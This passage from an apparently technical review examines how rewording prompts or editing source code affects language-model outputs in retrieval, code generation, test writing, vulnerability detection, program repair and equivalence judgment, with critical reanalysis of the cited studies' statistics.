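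The researchers then looked for words and phrases that were more common in the stable, high-scoring group. They found technical terms such as "algorithm" and "protocol", and explicit directions such as "compare and contrast". In the August version, the title inside the chart of these phrases labels the group "High-Sensitivity", which contradicts the caption and the text and is probably an error. Technical terms may also simply be more common in tasks that have fewer acceptable answers.

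To test whether such wording causes stability, Xie and colleagues had an automated agent add it to prompts in six kinds of task. For code, the average score rose from 77.2 to 83.2 and the standard deviation fell from 13.0 to 7.7. For creative writing, the standard deviation fell from 9.1 to 4.3, but so did the average score, from 78.9 to 72.6. Medical prompts also became more stable and scored slightly worse, so greater stability doesn't always bring better answers.

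The revised prompts often ask for something more specific. In one example, "Write a python function to sort a list" becomes a request for the QuickSort algorithm, with requirements for empty lists and running time. Answers to the second request will vary less because it permits fewer solutions. Making prompts more specific is useful advice, but the drop in variation doesn't show that a model has become more robust to rewordings of the same request. Like entropy in the X-ray tests, these features can't show which variant of a prompt is the riskiest.

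The retrieval study gives the best evidence that the kind of rewording provides information that the amount doesn't. A tester who knew only that one variant had typos and another had redundant wording could have predicted which would harm an embedding retriever more, while the similarity scores would have led to the wrong prediction. With BM25, the tester's prediction would have been wrong for 10% typos, so the tester would first need to measure how each kind of change affects the system in question.

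## Code generation when the written request is altered

The retrieval study mostly compared different kinds of rewording, each at a single strength. In *Code Roulette*, Paleyes, Sendyka and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of the amount of rewording from the effect of its kind by varying the rate of each kind of change in written requests for computer programs. They found that more of the same change generally makes the generated program differ more from the one the original request produced, but different kinds of change applied at the same rate have very different effects.

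### Typos, synonyms and paraphrases at rising rates

The study used 62 requests. Twenty were old problems from LeetCode, a website for programming exercises, and twenty were problems that LeetCode posted in March 2025. The researchers wrote the other 22, which were open-ended. They tested GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, so the exact figures may not hold for current models.

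A program added typos by replacing a share of the characters with characters from neighbouring keys, and added synonyms by replacing a share of the words using WordNet, a database of word meanings. Both shares rose in steps from 0 to 1. Paraphrases can't be set by a share in this way, so Gemini wrote them and the researchers sorted them into three levels by their BLEU score against the original. For the researchers' own tasks, BLEU ranged from 0 to 1 while BERTScore stayed between 0.95 and 1.

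Each model answered every version five times at a temperature of 0. The researchers compared each of the five programs from the altered request with each of the five from the original, and averaged the scores.

### Comparing programs by their syntax trees

TSED (tree similarity of edit distance) measured how similar the programs were. *Revisiting Code Similarity Evaluation with Abstract Syntax Tree Edit Distance* (Song, Lothritz and colleagues, 2024) extended this score from database queries to general programming languages. TSED uses the tree-edit formula given earlier, so identical trees score 1.

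One of their examples compares two functions that return the larger of two numbers. The first uses a condition:

```
def max_of_two(a, b):
    if a > b:
        return a
    else:
        return b
```

The second uses a built-in function:

```
def max_of_two(a, b):
    return max(a, b)
```

The first tree contains a comparison and two branches, and the second has a single function call in their place. TSED is 0.444, so the edit distance is about 56% of the number of nodes in the larger tree, although the functions do the same thing. Song and colleagues also compare two loops that calculate different formulas, which score 0.8 because their trees have almost the same shape.

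TSED therefore measures a change in form. Song and colleagues compared programs written by GPT-3.5 with reference solutions in six languages. The average TSED was between 0.14 and 0.37, depending on the language, yet 56–68% of the programs gave the right results. In five of the six languages, even the TSED cut-off that best separated working programs from broken ones classified programs correctly less often than guessing that every program works.

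Paleyes and colleagues measured the form of the generated code because people have to read, review and maintain it. They also tried BERTScore, but all 26,532 scores were above 0.91, a range too narrow to distinguish the programs well.

### An early drop, then a plateau

As the typo rate rose, average code similarity fell quickly in all four models, then levelled off at around 0.3 once the rate reached about 0.6. Text with that many typos is almost unreadable. Paleyes and colleagues describe the resulting programs as radically different from the originals. However, a similarity of 0.3 doesn't show that the programs were wrong, and it is within the range that Song and colleagues found between GPT-3.5's programs and the reference solutions.

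Synonyms had a milder effect. Similarity dropped when the rate rose from 0 to 0.1 and changed slowly after that. It ended just below 0.5 for Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, and never went below 0.6 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Paraphrasing also caused a clear drop at the lowest level of rewording and a gradual decline afterwards.

The researchers checked these differences with the Friedman test, which ranks the rates within matched sets of results to detect whether some consistently rank higher. The p-values were below 0.001 for typos and synonyms and below 0.02 for paraphrases. The researchers interpret these as evidence of a strong relationship, but p-values don't measure strength. The test also ignores the order of the rates, so it can't show that similarity keeps falling as the rate rises. For synonyms and paraphrases, much of the result could come from the first increase in the rate alone.

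Some of the deviation occurs without any edits. When GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash received the same unaltered request again, their programs had an average similarity of only about 0.9, even at a temperature of 0. The other two models were less stable. If similarity falls to 0.5 for a model that starts at 0.9, the edits account for roughly 0.4 of the 0.5 shortfall from 1. The correction is larger for the open-ended tasks, where repeat runs of the original request had a similarity of about 0.7. Similarity on these tasks fell below 0.5 once 10% of the prompt had changed.

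### Why equal rates aren't equal doses

A 10% rate alters one character in ten for typos but one word in ten for synonyms. If typos fall at random, a five-letter word has a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of containing none, so a 10% rate damages about four such words in ten. At a 60% rate, only 1% of five-letter words remain intact. This may explain why the typo curve levels off there, since few intact words are left to damage.

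Counting damaged words instead wouldn't make typos and synonyms equivalent, because a synonym usually keeps some of the meaning of the word it replaces. The rate is therefore useful for comparing a lightly misspelled request with a heavily misspelled one, but not for comparing typos with synonyms. Even within one kind of change, the rate is most informative where similarity changes quickly with it. Knowing whether 30% or 70% of the words were replaced with synonyms helps little if similarity hardly changes between those rates.

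Each point on these curves is also an average of about 3,400 comparisons, but all of them come from the same 62 tasks, and the researchers don't report how often a single request follows the average curve. A tester could use the curves to choose how much noise to add to a whole test set, but the results are weaker evidence about which of two variants of one request will change the program more.

Differences between people's requests can also be hard to express as a rate. In a small additional test, a language model rewrote vague requests in the style of four people with different backgrounds. ChatGPT wrote code for the imagined software engineers, but when the imagined English teacher asked for the computer to "write up" financial reports, it explained how to send it the data and wrote no program. However, the model playing these people could add details to the requests, so the variants didn't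 all ask for the same thing.

### Familiar problems survive more damage

The programs changed least for the old LeetCode problems, which the models had probably seen in training. For the problems from March 2025, similarity fell below 0.5 only after more than half of the prompt had changed, compared with 10% for the researchers' own tasks.

This seems to conflict with *SPENCE*, where accuracy on database questions fell most steeply on the benchmarks that the models had probably memorised. But memorisation can make a model more or less sensitive to rewording, depending on how much of the original text it needs to recall the answer. Accuracy falls with distance from the original wording if a modest change prevents recall, but the output hardly changes if a garbled fragment is enough. An earlier study by members of the same group, *LLM Performance for Code Generation on Noisy Tasks* (2025),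 made ten increasingly damaged versions of each task with typos, deleted words or missing endings. Paleyes and colleagues cite it as showing that models can still solve well-known LeetCode problems when the text is completely obscured.

Memorisation could explain the difference between the sets, but so could the type of task. LeetCode problems specify exactly what a function should return, and many have a standard solution. The researchers' own tasks include games and applications, which leave more choices open. Programs for such tasks would vary more even if the models had seen none of the problems before.

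### Sentence similarity beside pass rates

In *NLPerturbator*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2024) altered the requests in two sets of short Python problems and ran the code that six open-weight models wrote in response. They tested 18 kinds of change that most of the 52 practitioners they surveyed considered realistic. On one set, MBPP, turning an instruction into a question ("Can you write...?") lowered the average pass rate from 47.1% to 44.2%, the largest drop for any kind of change. Extra spaces between words lowered it only to 46.7%. In one case the question form led a model to swap "true" and "false" in a function that checks whether a number is odd. The effects were mostly small, though, and on the other set, HumanEval, typos and extra spaces inside words did slightly more harm than questions.

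Chen and colleagues didn't report how similar their variants were to the originals. Rabbi, Ding and Yang (2025), in *A Multi-Language Perspective on the Robustness of LLM Code Generation*, report both similarity and pass rates for 164 programming problems in Java, C++ and JavaScript. They altered the docstring, which describes in English what a function should do, or the function's name. They also altered partly written code, which is a different test. They made five versions of each problem for every kind of change, and counted a problem as solved only if the model's programs for all five versions passed every test.

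The researchers measure similarity as the cosine similarity between embeddings from the MPNet model. They use it to confirm that the changes are small, and don't test whether it predicts the drop in pass rate. A separate analysis found more failures among docstrings with more changed tokens, especially in Java and JavaScript, but it didn't compare the individual kinds of change.

The table compares the two sets of figures. The drop is the share of the original pass rate lost, averaged over the three languages and the two strongest models, Magicoder 7B and Qwen2.5-Coder 7B. The other four models solved so few of the original problems (2% in one case) that their percentage drops are unreliable.

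| Change to the docstring | Average similarity | Average drop in pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Random capital letters | 1.00 | 47% |
| Past tense | 0.98 | 28% |
| Future tense | 0.97 | 33% |
| Changed word endings | 0.95 | 31% |
| Translation into another language and back | 0.93 | 33% |
| Inserted synonyms | 0.90 | 40% |
| Swapped letters | 0.90 | 39% |
| Added or removed spaces | 0.89 | 44% |
| Replaced words (synonyms) | 0.88 | 49% |
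| Keyboard typos | 0.86 | 46% |

The two orders agree well except in the first row, capital letters. Spearman's coefficient across the other nine kinds of change is about −0.9, which strongly supports the hypothesis at the level of group averages. Including capital letters weakens the correlation to about −0.5, and ten unrelated points would give one at least that strong roughly 15% of the time.

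A similarity of 1.00 suggests that MPNet ignores capitalisation. Capitalisation does affect the code models, so the score doesn't reflect a change that makes their output much worse. The amount of capitalisation may matter too. Chen and colleagues found almost no effect from occasional extra capitals, whereas Rabbi and colleagues scattered them through the whole docstring, as in "FilTer aN inpuT lisT". The two studies used different models and scoring rules, so this comparison is only suggestive.

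The agreement in the other nine rows could partly come from the rule that all five versions must succeed. Random typos produce five different docstrings, but translating a sentence into another language and back can produce the same one five times, and changing the tense probably does too. If each distinct version had an 8% chance of breaking a working program, five independent versions would cause at least one failure 34% of the time, while five identical ones would do so only 8% of the time if the model always gave the same answer. The changes with the highest similarity scores may therefore have had fewer chances to fail. This can't explain the whole order, because changes to word endings are also random and still did less harm than typos.

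The rule also makes the drops look large. The average drop for docstring changes in these two models was 39% when all five versions had to succeed, but 10% when only three did. Rabbi and colleagues didn't require five successes from the unaltered prompt, so some of the 39% drop may be ordinary variation between runs.

### Function names and repaired descriptions

For function names, similarity hardly predicts the drop. The average similarity of an altered name to the original ranged from 0.58 for typos to 0.93 for changed word endings, but the drop in the same two models was between 25% and 28% for all six kinds of change.

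Changes to names also had lower similarity scores than changes to docstrings, yet they did less damage. This is probably because the score compares the names alone. A typo alters a large part of a two-word name, but the model can still read the full description of the task. Scores for the whole prompt would be much higher, so a tester shouldn't expect the same risk from a name change and a docstring change that both score 0.6.

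Rabbi and colleagues also asked Magicoder to correct the spelling and grammar of each altered docstring before writing the program. On average, this fixed 6.4% of cases in C++, 7.4% in Java and 11.7% in JavaScript, but caused failures in another 4–6% that had worked with the altered text. It helped mainly with spacing errors and misspellings. Replaced words and back-translated sentences were usually grammatical already, so the model had no obvious error to correct, and its rewrite sometimes moved further from the original meaning.

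### One wrong character

A prompt with one character changed is almost identical to the original by most similarity scores. In *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities*, Sternfeld, Dolamic and Kucharavy (2026) tested whether such a change can make a generated program insecure. The benchmark they used has one test for whether the program works and another for whether it avoids a particular security weakness.

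The prompts averaged 100 to 146 tokens (words or word pieces), depending on the model and programming language. For each token, the researchers made 18 variants: six with one wrong character, six with three wrong characters, and six with the whole token replaced by a similar one. They ran these on CodeLlama 70B, Qwen3-Coder 30B and DeepSeek-Coder 33B.

For every model, some single-character changes to the request turned secure code into insecure code. In one case, a wrong letter in the word "otherwise" led the model to leave out a safety check when writing a program that unpacks files. Some edits made insecure code secure, but the edits made the code less secure overall.

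Random variation between runs explains little of this. The researchers ran each original prompt three times at a temperature of 0, and the test results differed in only 2 of 324 cases. The lower stability in *Code Roulette* is consistent with this, because two programs can have different syntax trees and still pass the same tests. Comparisons of syntax trees therefore need to allow for more background variation than comparisons of test results.

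Sternfeld and colleagues report no large difference in damage among one wrong character, three wrong characters and a replaced token. The position of the edit mattered more, and the most harmful edits tended to fall near the middle of the prompt. The exact replacement also mattered at most positions, where only a few of the 18 variants changed the result. At a few positions, nearly all of them changed it. The number of changed characters is the same for two single-character edits at different positions, and for two different wrong letters at the same position.

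*Code Roulette* measures the dose effect over a much wider range, from intact text to text with almost every word damaged. Both results can be true if the amount of damage matters over that range but is a poor predictor of which of several tiny edits will cause a failure.

The model's hidden states carry some of the missing information. Sternfeld and colleagues trained small classifiers to predict, from the hidden state at the end of the prompt, whether the program would be both functional and secure. The average AUC was about 0.70, with 0.75 for weaknesses caused by failing to check input and 0.67 for those caused by one unsafe setting. The researchers suggest that a model determines a program's overall structure before it starts writing and individual settings later. They grouped the weaknesses by hand and note that the grouping still needs independent confirmation.

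This forecast requires running the model on the altered prompt, but not generating or testing the program. The classifiers rank variants of the same request, which is what a tester needs. However, the researchers trained a separate classifier for each model, language and weakness, using test results from other edits to the same small set of prompts. An AUC of 0.70 on further edits to those prompts doesn't show that the method would work on a new request, for which no failures are known yet.

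## Programming tasks when the source code itself is altered

Source code allows a cleaner test of the hypothesis than written requests do, since two programs either give the same outputs for the same inputs or they don't. No method can settle this for every pair of programs, but for small edits it is often obvious. This function adds tax to a price:

```
def final_price(cost, tax):
    total = cost + tax
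    rounded = round(total, 2)
    return rounded
```

This version has new names for two variables:

```
def final_price(cost, tax):
    x = cost + tax
    y = round(x, 2)
    return y
```

And this one has a different operator:

```
def final_price(cost, tax):
    total = cost - tax
    rounded = round(total, 2)
    return rounded
```

Renaming the variables takes 24 single-character edits, while changing the plus sign to a minus sign takes one, so the version with the minus sign is much closer to the original as text. The renamed version is closer in behaviour. For a cost of 10 and a tax of 2, it returns 12, as the original does, while the version with the minus sign returns 8. A model that responds to the text should change its output more after the renaming, while a model that responds to behaviour should change it only when the operator changes.

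Of the four main studies below, only the vulnerability detector study correlates a similarity score with a model's results. The program repair study correlates results with familiarity instead, and the other two only allow comparisons between groups of edits.

### Writing tests for an altered program

A unit test runs part of a program on a chosen input and checks the result against an expected value. In *Evaluating LLM-Based Test Generation Under Software Evolution*, Haroon, Khan and Gulzar (2026) asked eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to write unit tests for Java and Python programs. For each model, they kept only the programs whose tests all passed. Then they edited each program and gave the new version to the same model in a fresh session, again asking for tests that pass and cover as much of the code as possible.

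Five kinds of edit changed the program's behaviour, for example by replacing + with − or ending a loop one step early. Nine other kinds, such as renaming variables, removing comments or adding a loop that does nothing, left the behaviour unchanged. In total, the models wrote tests for 22,374 program variants.

In the table, line coverage is the share of a program's lines that the tests run, and branch coverage is the share of the possible outcomes of its decisions that the tests reach. Two tests match if they run the same lines. Churn is the number of new tests plus the number of discarded ones.

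| | Original program | Harmless edit | Behaviour-changing edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average lines edited | – | 2.4 | 1.0 |
| Tests that pass | 100% | 78.9% | 66.5% |
| Line coverage | 79.3% | 73.7% | 67.4% |
| Branch coverage | 76.1% | 69.2% | 60.6% |
| Tests that match the original suite | – | 18.1% | 29.3% |
| Churn per program | – | 22.7 | 18.5 |

The tests changed more after harmless edits, which left the old tests correct, than after edits that changed the program's behaviour. The pass rate fell further after behaviour-changing edits, which suggests that the models often overlooked them. A model that misses such an edit will expect the old outputs and write tests that fail. Of the 23,977 tests that failed on these programs, 99% passed on the original program. In one case, the original program counted distinct strings, and the edit made it skip the last one. GPT-5.2 wrote a test with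 ten different strings that expected the answer 10, but the edited program returned 9.

Haroon and colleagues attribute such errors to programs that the models saw in training. That may be right, but a model could also infer the program's purpose from the rest of the code. Either way, the size of the edit is a better predictor of how much the tests change than the edit's effect on the program's behaviour.

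This comparison has only two groups, which differ in more than the number of edited lines. Some harmless edits also had disproportionately large effects. When the researchers added an unused parameter to a function, the models wrote an average of 8.1 tests, compared with 13.2 for the originals. Line coverage fell to 65.7%, below the average for behaviour-changing edits. The study gives no correlation between the number of edited lines and churn, so it doesn't show whether edit size predicts churn within either group.

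The models didn't write a second set of tests for the unaltered programs, so it's unclear how much of the churn is ordinary variation between runs. This is more of a problem because the programs were selected for having fully passing tests. Gemini 2.5 Flash needed 2,155 Python programs to get 100. Some of those 100 probably passed by luck, and a second set of tests for the same program could easily have included a failing one. The fall from 100% to 78.9% therefore overstates the effect of harmless edits. The difference between the two kinds of edit is more reliable, because both start from programs selected in the same way.

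The churn figures may also favour the behaviour-changing edits. Several of the harmless edits add or remove lines, so a test that behaves exactly as before may run a different set of lines. The paper doesn't explain how it matched tests in these cases.

About a fifth of the tests failed after harmless edits. Since these edits don't change how the program behaves, those tests should normally fail on the original too. Yet of the 119,163 tests written after behaviour-changing edits, at most 240 failed on both the original and the edited program. This difference is hard to explain, but some harmless edits may have caused failures in other ways, such as through misleading comments or a parameter that the tests didn't supply.

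As with the chest X-ray questions, robustness depended a lot on the model. After harmless edits, 90.9% of the tests from GPT-5 Mini passed, compared with 55.9% of those from Nemotron 3 Nano, a smaller model.

### Vulnerable functions and their repairs

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?*, trained five small open-weight models to say whether a C or C++ function has a security vulnerability. They tested the models on vulnerable functions, each paired with its developers' fixed version. The correct answer differs between the two versions, so here a good model should change its answer.

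The researchers grouped the pairs by CodeBLEU in steps of 0.05. These are the results for Qwen3-8B. The last column is for a copy they trained to write out its reasoning before answering.

| CodeBLEU | Vulnerable functions flagged | Repaired functions flagged | Accuracy | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.95 | 47.0% | 39.4% | 53.8% | 53.2% |
| 0.90–0.95 | 47.6% | 32.9% | 57.4% | 51.8% |
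| 0.85–0.90 | 54.1% | 38.5% | 57.8% | 53.9% |
| 0.80–0.85 | 56.2% | 34.9% | 60.7% | 54.8% |
| 0.75–0.80 | 61.3% | 33.1% | 64.1% | 55.8% |

Without reasoning, the model flagged vulnerable functions more often than repaired ones, by 7.6 percentage points in the most similar group and 28.2 points in the least similar group. Its answers changed less when the two versions were more alike, as the hypothesis predicts.

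Accuracy rises at every step, so Spearman's coefficient across the five groups is −1. But Huang and colleagues report a coefficient of only −0.074 for the individual functions, so CodeBLEU explains about 0.5% of the variance in ranks. The coefficients for the other four models lie between −0.03 and −0.07. All five coefficients are statistically significant because the test set contains thousands of functions. As with the chest X-ray questions, the relation is strong between groups but very weak for individual pairs, so CodeBLEU would hardly help a tester find the repairs that a model will miss.

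Even the trend between groups doesn't show that the models judge functions by how much text changed. A smaller repair gives any reader fewer differences to judge from, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that such pairs would be harder for a human expert too. The labels may also be unreliable, since the researchers describe the label accuracy of their three source datasets only as above 50%. Wrong labels would pull the measured accuracy towards 50% and weaken the correlation.

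The models trained to reason showed no significant correlation with CodeBLEU. They may rely less on surface differences, but their accuracy was so close to 50% in every group that there was little room for a trend.

A separate test used seven harmless edits, such as renaming parameters, adding comments and inserting code that never runs. It measured F1, which combines the share of vulnerable functions a model finds with the share of its warnings that are correct. On the same programs, F1 fell by 3.9 to 7.2 points for the models trained without reasoning and mostly by no more than 1.1 points for those trained with it, so the difference came from the training.

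Training also affected how the models responded to repairs. Another copy of Qwen3-8B was trained on vulnerable functions and unrelated safe ones, but no repaired versions. It flagged 97.5% of the vulnerable functions in the test pairs and 94.4% of the repaired ones, so removing the vulnerability barely changed how often it flagged a function.

### Repairing familiar code

When a model has seen a program in training, its familiarity with that program may predict robustness better than the edited version's similarity to the original. De Koning, Asgari and colleagues (2026) tested this on bugs in Java functions in *A Metamorphic Testing Approach to Diagnosing Memorization in LLM-Based Program Repair*. Metamorphic testing means changing an input in a way that should have a known effect on the output. In this study, the changes should have had no effect.

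The researchers rewrote each faulty function without changing its behaviour. They replaced names with synonyms, turned "for" loops into "while" loops, swapped the two sides of comparisons and nested one condition inside another. They chose rewrites that human raters in earlier work had found natural. Each model had ten attempts at fixing the original function and ten at fixing the rewritten one, and an attempt succeeded if at least one of its proposed fixes passed all the tests.

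Most of the bugs came from Defects4J, an older collection that was probably in the models' training data. Newer bugs came from GitBug-Java, which covers January to October 2023. The averages include only bugs that the model had fixed at least once in their original form.

| Model | Defects4J, original | Defects4J, rewritten | Change (points) | Change on GitBug-Java (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
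| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.3% | 72.4% | −4.9 | +0.3 |
| GPT-4o | 65.9% | 61.9% | −4.0 | +1.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 57.2% | 51.4% | −5.8 | −8.7 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 44.4% | 36.1% | −8.3 | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35.1% | 19.1% | −16.0 | – |
| Mistral 7B | 25.6% | 18.7% | −6.9 | – |
| StarCoder2 7B | 13.9% | 6.1% | −7.8 | – |

All the drops on Defects4J are statistically significant, but none of the changes on the newer GitBug-Java are. This fits the idea that rewriting code hurts performance mainly when the model has memorised the original, but GitBug-Java provided only 37 usable bugs for Claude, 17 for GPT-4o and 15 for GPT-4o mini. With so few bugs, a drop of four or five points could easily go undetected.

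The rule for including bugs also exaggerates the drops, especially for weak models. Suppose a model can fix a certain bug 5% of the time. The bug is included only if at least one of the ten original attempts succeeds, and in those cases the measured success rate averages 12.5%. Ten more attempts would average 5%, an apparent drop of 7.5 points even if the rewriting had no effect. StarCoder2's whole drop is about this size. But luck can't explain the most extreme cases, such as a bug that Claude fixed in all ten original attempts and in none of the ten after rewriting.

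De Koning and colleagues measured familiarity by negative log-likelihood. A model assigns a probability *p* to each word piece in the original file, given the pieces before it, and the negative log-likelihood is the average of −log *p*. A probability of 0.9 contributes 0.11, and a probability of 0.1 contributes 2.30. A low value means that the model predicted the file well, perhaps because the file was in its training data or because the code is simple or conventional. The measure requires access to the model's probabilities, so the researchers could use it only for the four open-weight models.

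On Defects4J, all four models had their largest average drop in success rate on the most familiar fifth of the bugs. Spearman's coefficient between negative log-likelihood and the change in success rate was 0.17 for Llama, 0.22 for Mistral, 0.30 for Gemma and 0.40 for StarCoder2, although the StarCoder2 result was not statistically significant. A positive value means that success fell less on less familiar code.

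The paper's abstract calls this a strong correlation, but familiarity explains only about 3–16% of the variance in ranks. These coefficients also cover only the more familiar half of the bugs. For three of the four models, the drops became larger again on the least familiar code, so the correlation across all the bugs would probably be weaker.

Part of the correlation may arise because models fix familiar bugs more often to begin with. A success rate of 90% can fall much further than one of 10%, and the drops were largest for bugs that a model had originally fixed at least 70% of the time. The correlations don't adjust for this.

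Familiarity is still a plausible alternative to similarity as a predictor of robustness, and it fits the explanation for why accuracy on old database questions fell as the wording moved away from the original. A tester can compute it before writing any variants. But like entropy in the X-ray tests, it has the same value for every variant of an original, so it can suggest which programs are at risk but not which edits will make the model fail. The two measures may work best together if distance from the original matters mainly when the model has memorised that original. The repair study can't test this because it includes no similarity score.

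The kind of edit matters. Nesting one condition inside another was linked to lower success for both Claude and GPT-4o, whereas renaming alone rarely did harm, except to Gemma 2. *CLARC* (2026), a benchmark for code search, found that embeddings of a program move further when renaming changes a larger share of its text. A thorough renaming might therefore produce a low similarity score even if it made little difference to the repair.

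In other tasks, too, some edits affect models more than others. *Are Large Language Models Robust in Understanding Code Against Semantics-Preserving Mutations?* (2025) asked models to predict what programs would output. On one benchmark, renaming variables improved the accuracy of most open-weight models, while structural rewrites such as loop unrolling (writing out a loop's steps one after another) lowered Gemini 3's accuracy by about 50 points. *Consistent or Sensitive?* (2026) tested models that revise code and found that changing how values pass between variables did more harm than inserting code with no effect, which did relatively little.

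### Judging whether two programs are equivalent

Researchers can ask a model directly whether a program's behaviour has changed, rather than inferring from other tasks whether it notices. *LLMs are Brittle to Simple Code Transformations* (Oza, Govil and colleagues, 2025) introduced CETBench, a set of program pairs for this purpose. To make some of the pairs, the researchers started with two identical copies of a program and applied one to five edits. Each kind of edit has a harmless form and a form that breaks the program. For example, renaming a variable everywhere is harmless, but renaming it in only some places is not. The researchers ran tests to confirm the effect of the edits.

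The table shows how often models judged these edited copies correctly. The correct answer is "equivalent" after harmless edits and "not equivalent" after breaking ones.

| Model | Correct after harmless edits | Correct after breaking edits |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 99.5% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 98.0% | 30.5% |
| GPT-4o | 97.0% | 81.0% |
| GPT-5-nano | 98.5% | 90.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 90.5% | 93.0% |

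DeepSeek-Coder labeled almost every pair of similar-looking programs as equivalent, whether or not they behaved the same. The newer models mostly distinguished equivalent pairs from non-equivalent ones. The edits changed the overall accuracy of GPT-4o, GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.1 by less than one point, with equal weight on equivalent and non-equivalent pairs and with pairs that didn't start as copies included. The brittleness in the paper's title therefore applies mainly to the older models.

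Appearance may still influence the newer models. GPT-5.1 recognised only 54.8% of equivalent pairs when the two programs were different solutions to the same problem with harmless edits. It recognised 57.1% of the same pairs before the edits, so the edits made little difference. However, Oza and colleagues didn't include the problem description in the prompt. Two correct solutions may behave differently on inputs that the problem rules out, so a model that hasn't seen the description could reasonably call them different.

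Sun, Uchôa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models on Cross-Language Code Functional Equivalence*, did include the description for their human-written programs. OpenAI's o4-mini recognised 80–84% of equivalent pairs of these programs in the same language, but judged 97% of pairs correctly on a benchmark of small automatic edits. They also examined how the model's answers varied with similarity and concluded that similarity partly influenced the answers. But the two sets also differ in length. The automatically edited programs averaged 8 lines and the human-written ones 35 to 110, depending on the language.

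Whether the number of edits predicts a model's errors can depend on whether the prompt asks for reasoning. In *SCRBench*, Saghatchian, Mahzoun and colleagues (2026) made one to five edits to short Python programs, at most one of which changed the program's behaviour. Llama 3.1 8B correctly judged whether the original and edited programs were equivalent for 78.6% of pairs with one edit and 60.7% of pairs with five. Qwen3-235B fell from 98.3% to 79.3% when it had to answer directly, but on the same programs it stayed above 99% at every number of edits when the prompt asked it to reason step by step.

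## Predicting failure before the reworded prompt is run

In most of the studies so far, researchers ran the variants first and then checked whether similarity matched the results. A tester who wants to avoid running every variant has to predict the results instead. *Benchmarking Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models* (Razavi, Soltangheis and colleagues, 2025) defines a task for this and introduces a dataset, PromptSET. The task is to predict, from only the text of a question, whether a particular language model will answer it correctly.

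### Ten wordings of each question

PromptSET contains 11,469 questions from HotpotQA and TriviaQA. Two small open-weight models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral NeMo, wrote nine variants of each question and then answered all ten wordings. The task definition requires each variant to ask for the same information as the original and to exceed a similarity threshold, but the paper does not specify the threshold.

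Some variants don't ask the same question as the original. One original asks "At which city do the Blue and White Niles meet?" Its variant asks for a "geographical location", and Llama's answer, "Sudan's confluence", is marked wrong because the expected answer is Khartoum. Another original asks which member of the Monkees was born in Maryland but grew up in Washington DC, while its variant asks only for the one with a connection to the capital. A predictor can therefore gain accuracy by detecting badly rewritten questions.

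The threshold keeps similarity scores within a narrow range, but Razavi and colleagues still found that models answered the closer variants correctly more often. They suggest that the models had seen similar wordings in training. Their evidence is two histograms that pool variants of different questions, and they report no correlation coefficient. Vaguer rewrites like the one about the Monkees probably also have lower similarity scores, so part of the trend may come from information lost in the rewording.

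### What a trained predictor adds

The researchers tested three kinds of predictor. The simplest was to ask the language model whether it could answer the question. The second kind came from research on search engines, where these methods estimate how well a query will work before anyone runs it. Four of them measure how specific the words in a question are, and a fifth, BERT-PE, learns from labelled examples. The third kind was an ordinary text classifier, also trained on labelled examples. Both trained predictors use BERT, a small language model from 2018.

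The table shows results for the variants that Llama wrote. Balanced accuracy, calculated here from the published scores, is the average of the percentage of answerable prompts and the percentage of unanswerable prompts that a predictor classifies correctly. A predictor that always makes the same prediction scores 50%.

| Predictor | TriviaQA accuracy | TriviaQA balanced | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA balanced |
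|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama's self-assessment | 47% | 51% | 17% | 51% |
| Four specificity measures | 48–51% | 48–50% | 53–57% | 46–54% |
| BERT classifier | 66% | – | 53% | – |
| BERT-PE | 65% | 65% | 71% | 66% |
| Always predicting failure | 55% | 50% | 89% | 50% |

The last row is calculated here from the paper's other scores, which imply that about 45% of the TriviaQA prompts and 11% of the HotpotQA prompts got correct answers. A tester who always predicted failure on HotpotQA would therefore have been right more often than any of the published methods.

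Llama greatly overestimated how often it would succeed, predicting success on about 97% of the TriviaQA prompts and 93% of the HotpotQA ones. The specificity measures did little better than chance, perhaps because, as Razavi and colleagues suggest, rewording a question hardly changes how specific it is.

BERT-PE adds information, since 21.7% of the HotpotQA prompts it marked as answerable got a correct answer, about twice the overall rate. The text classifier is harder to judge because its published HotpotQA scores are inconsistent. Its precision of 0.813 and recall of 0.017 would give an F1 of 0.03, but the paper reports 0.36.

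It's unclear whether even BERT-PE can tell a good wording from a bad one. Suppose a model correctly answers nine of ten wordings of an easy question and one of ten wordings of a hard question. A predictor that predicts success for every wording of the easy question and failure for every wording of the hard one is 90% accurate, although it never distinguishes between two wordings of the same question. Razavi and colleagues found that a model was more likely to answer the variants correctly if it had answered the original correctly, so recognising hard questions would help a lot on PromptSET. To test whether a predictor can tell wordings of the same question apart, which is what a tester needs, one would have to score its predictions within each question.

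### Later attempts

*VAP3*, an anonymous manuscript from 2025, tries to improve on BERT-PE by showing the predictor each prompt together with its variants and averaging the resulting predictions. It reports accuracies of 69.3% on TriviaQA and 73.0% on HotpotQA, compared with 64.8% and 71.0% for BERT-PE. But its scores imply that 67% of the TriviaQA prompts were answerable, while the BERT-PE scores, which it copies from the PromptSET paper, imply about 45%. The two methods therefore don't seem to have been evaluated on the same test data. *VAP3*'s balanced accuracy is about 63% on TriviaQA and 68% on HotpotQA, which isn't clearly better than BERT-PE's 65% and 66%.

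Predicting performance from the prompt's text worked better in a narrower setting. *Predicting LLM Performance from Prompt Linguistic Features* (Motger, Miaschi and colleagues, 2026) studied prompts that ask a model to classify software requirements as functional (what the system does) or non-functional (qualities such as speed). The study tested five open-weight models on 9,000 variants of 100 prompts, made by rewording the definitions of the two classes. Measurements of the text, such as sentence length and the density of conjunctions, explained 38–42% of the variance in performance.

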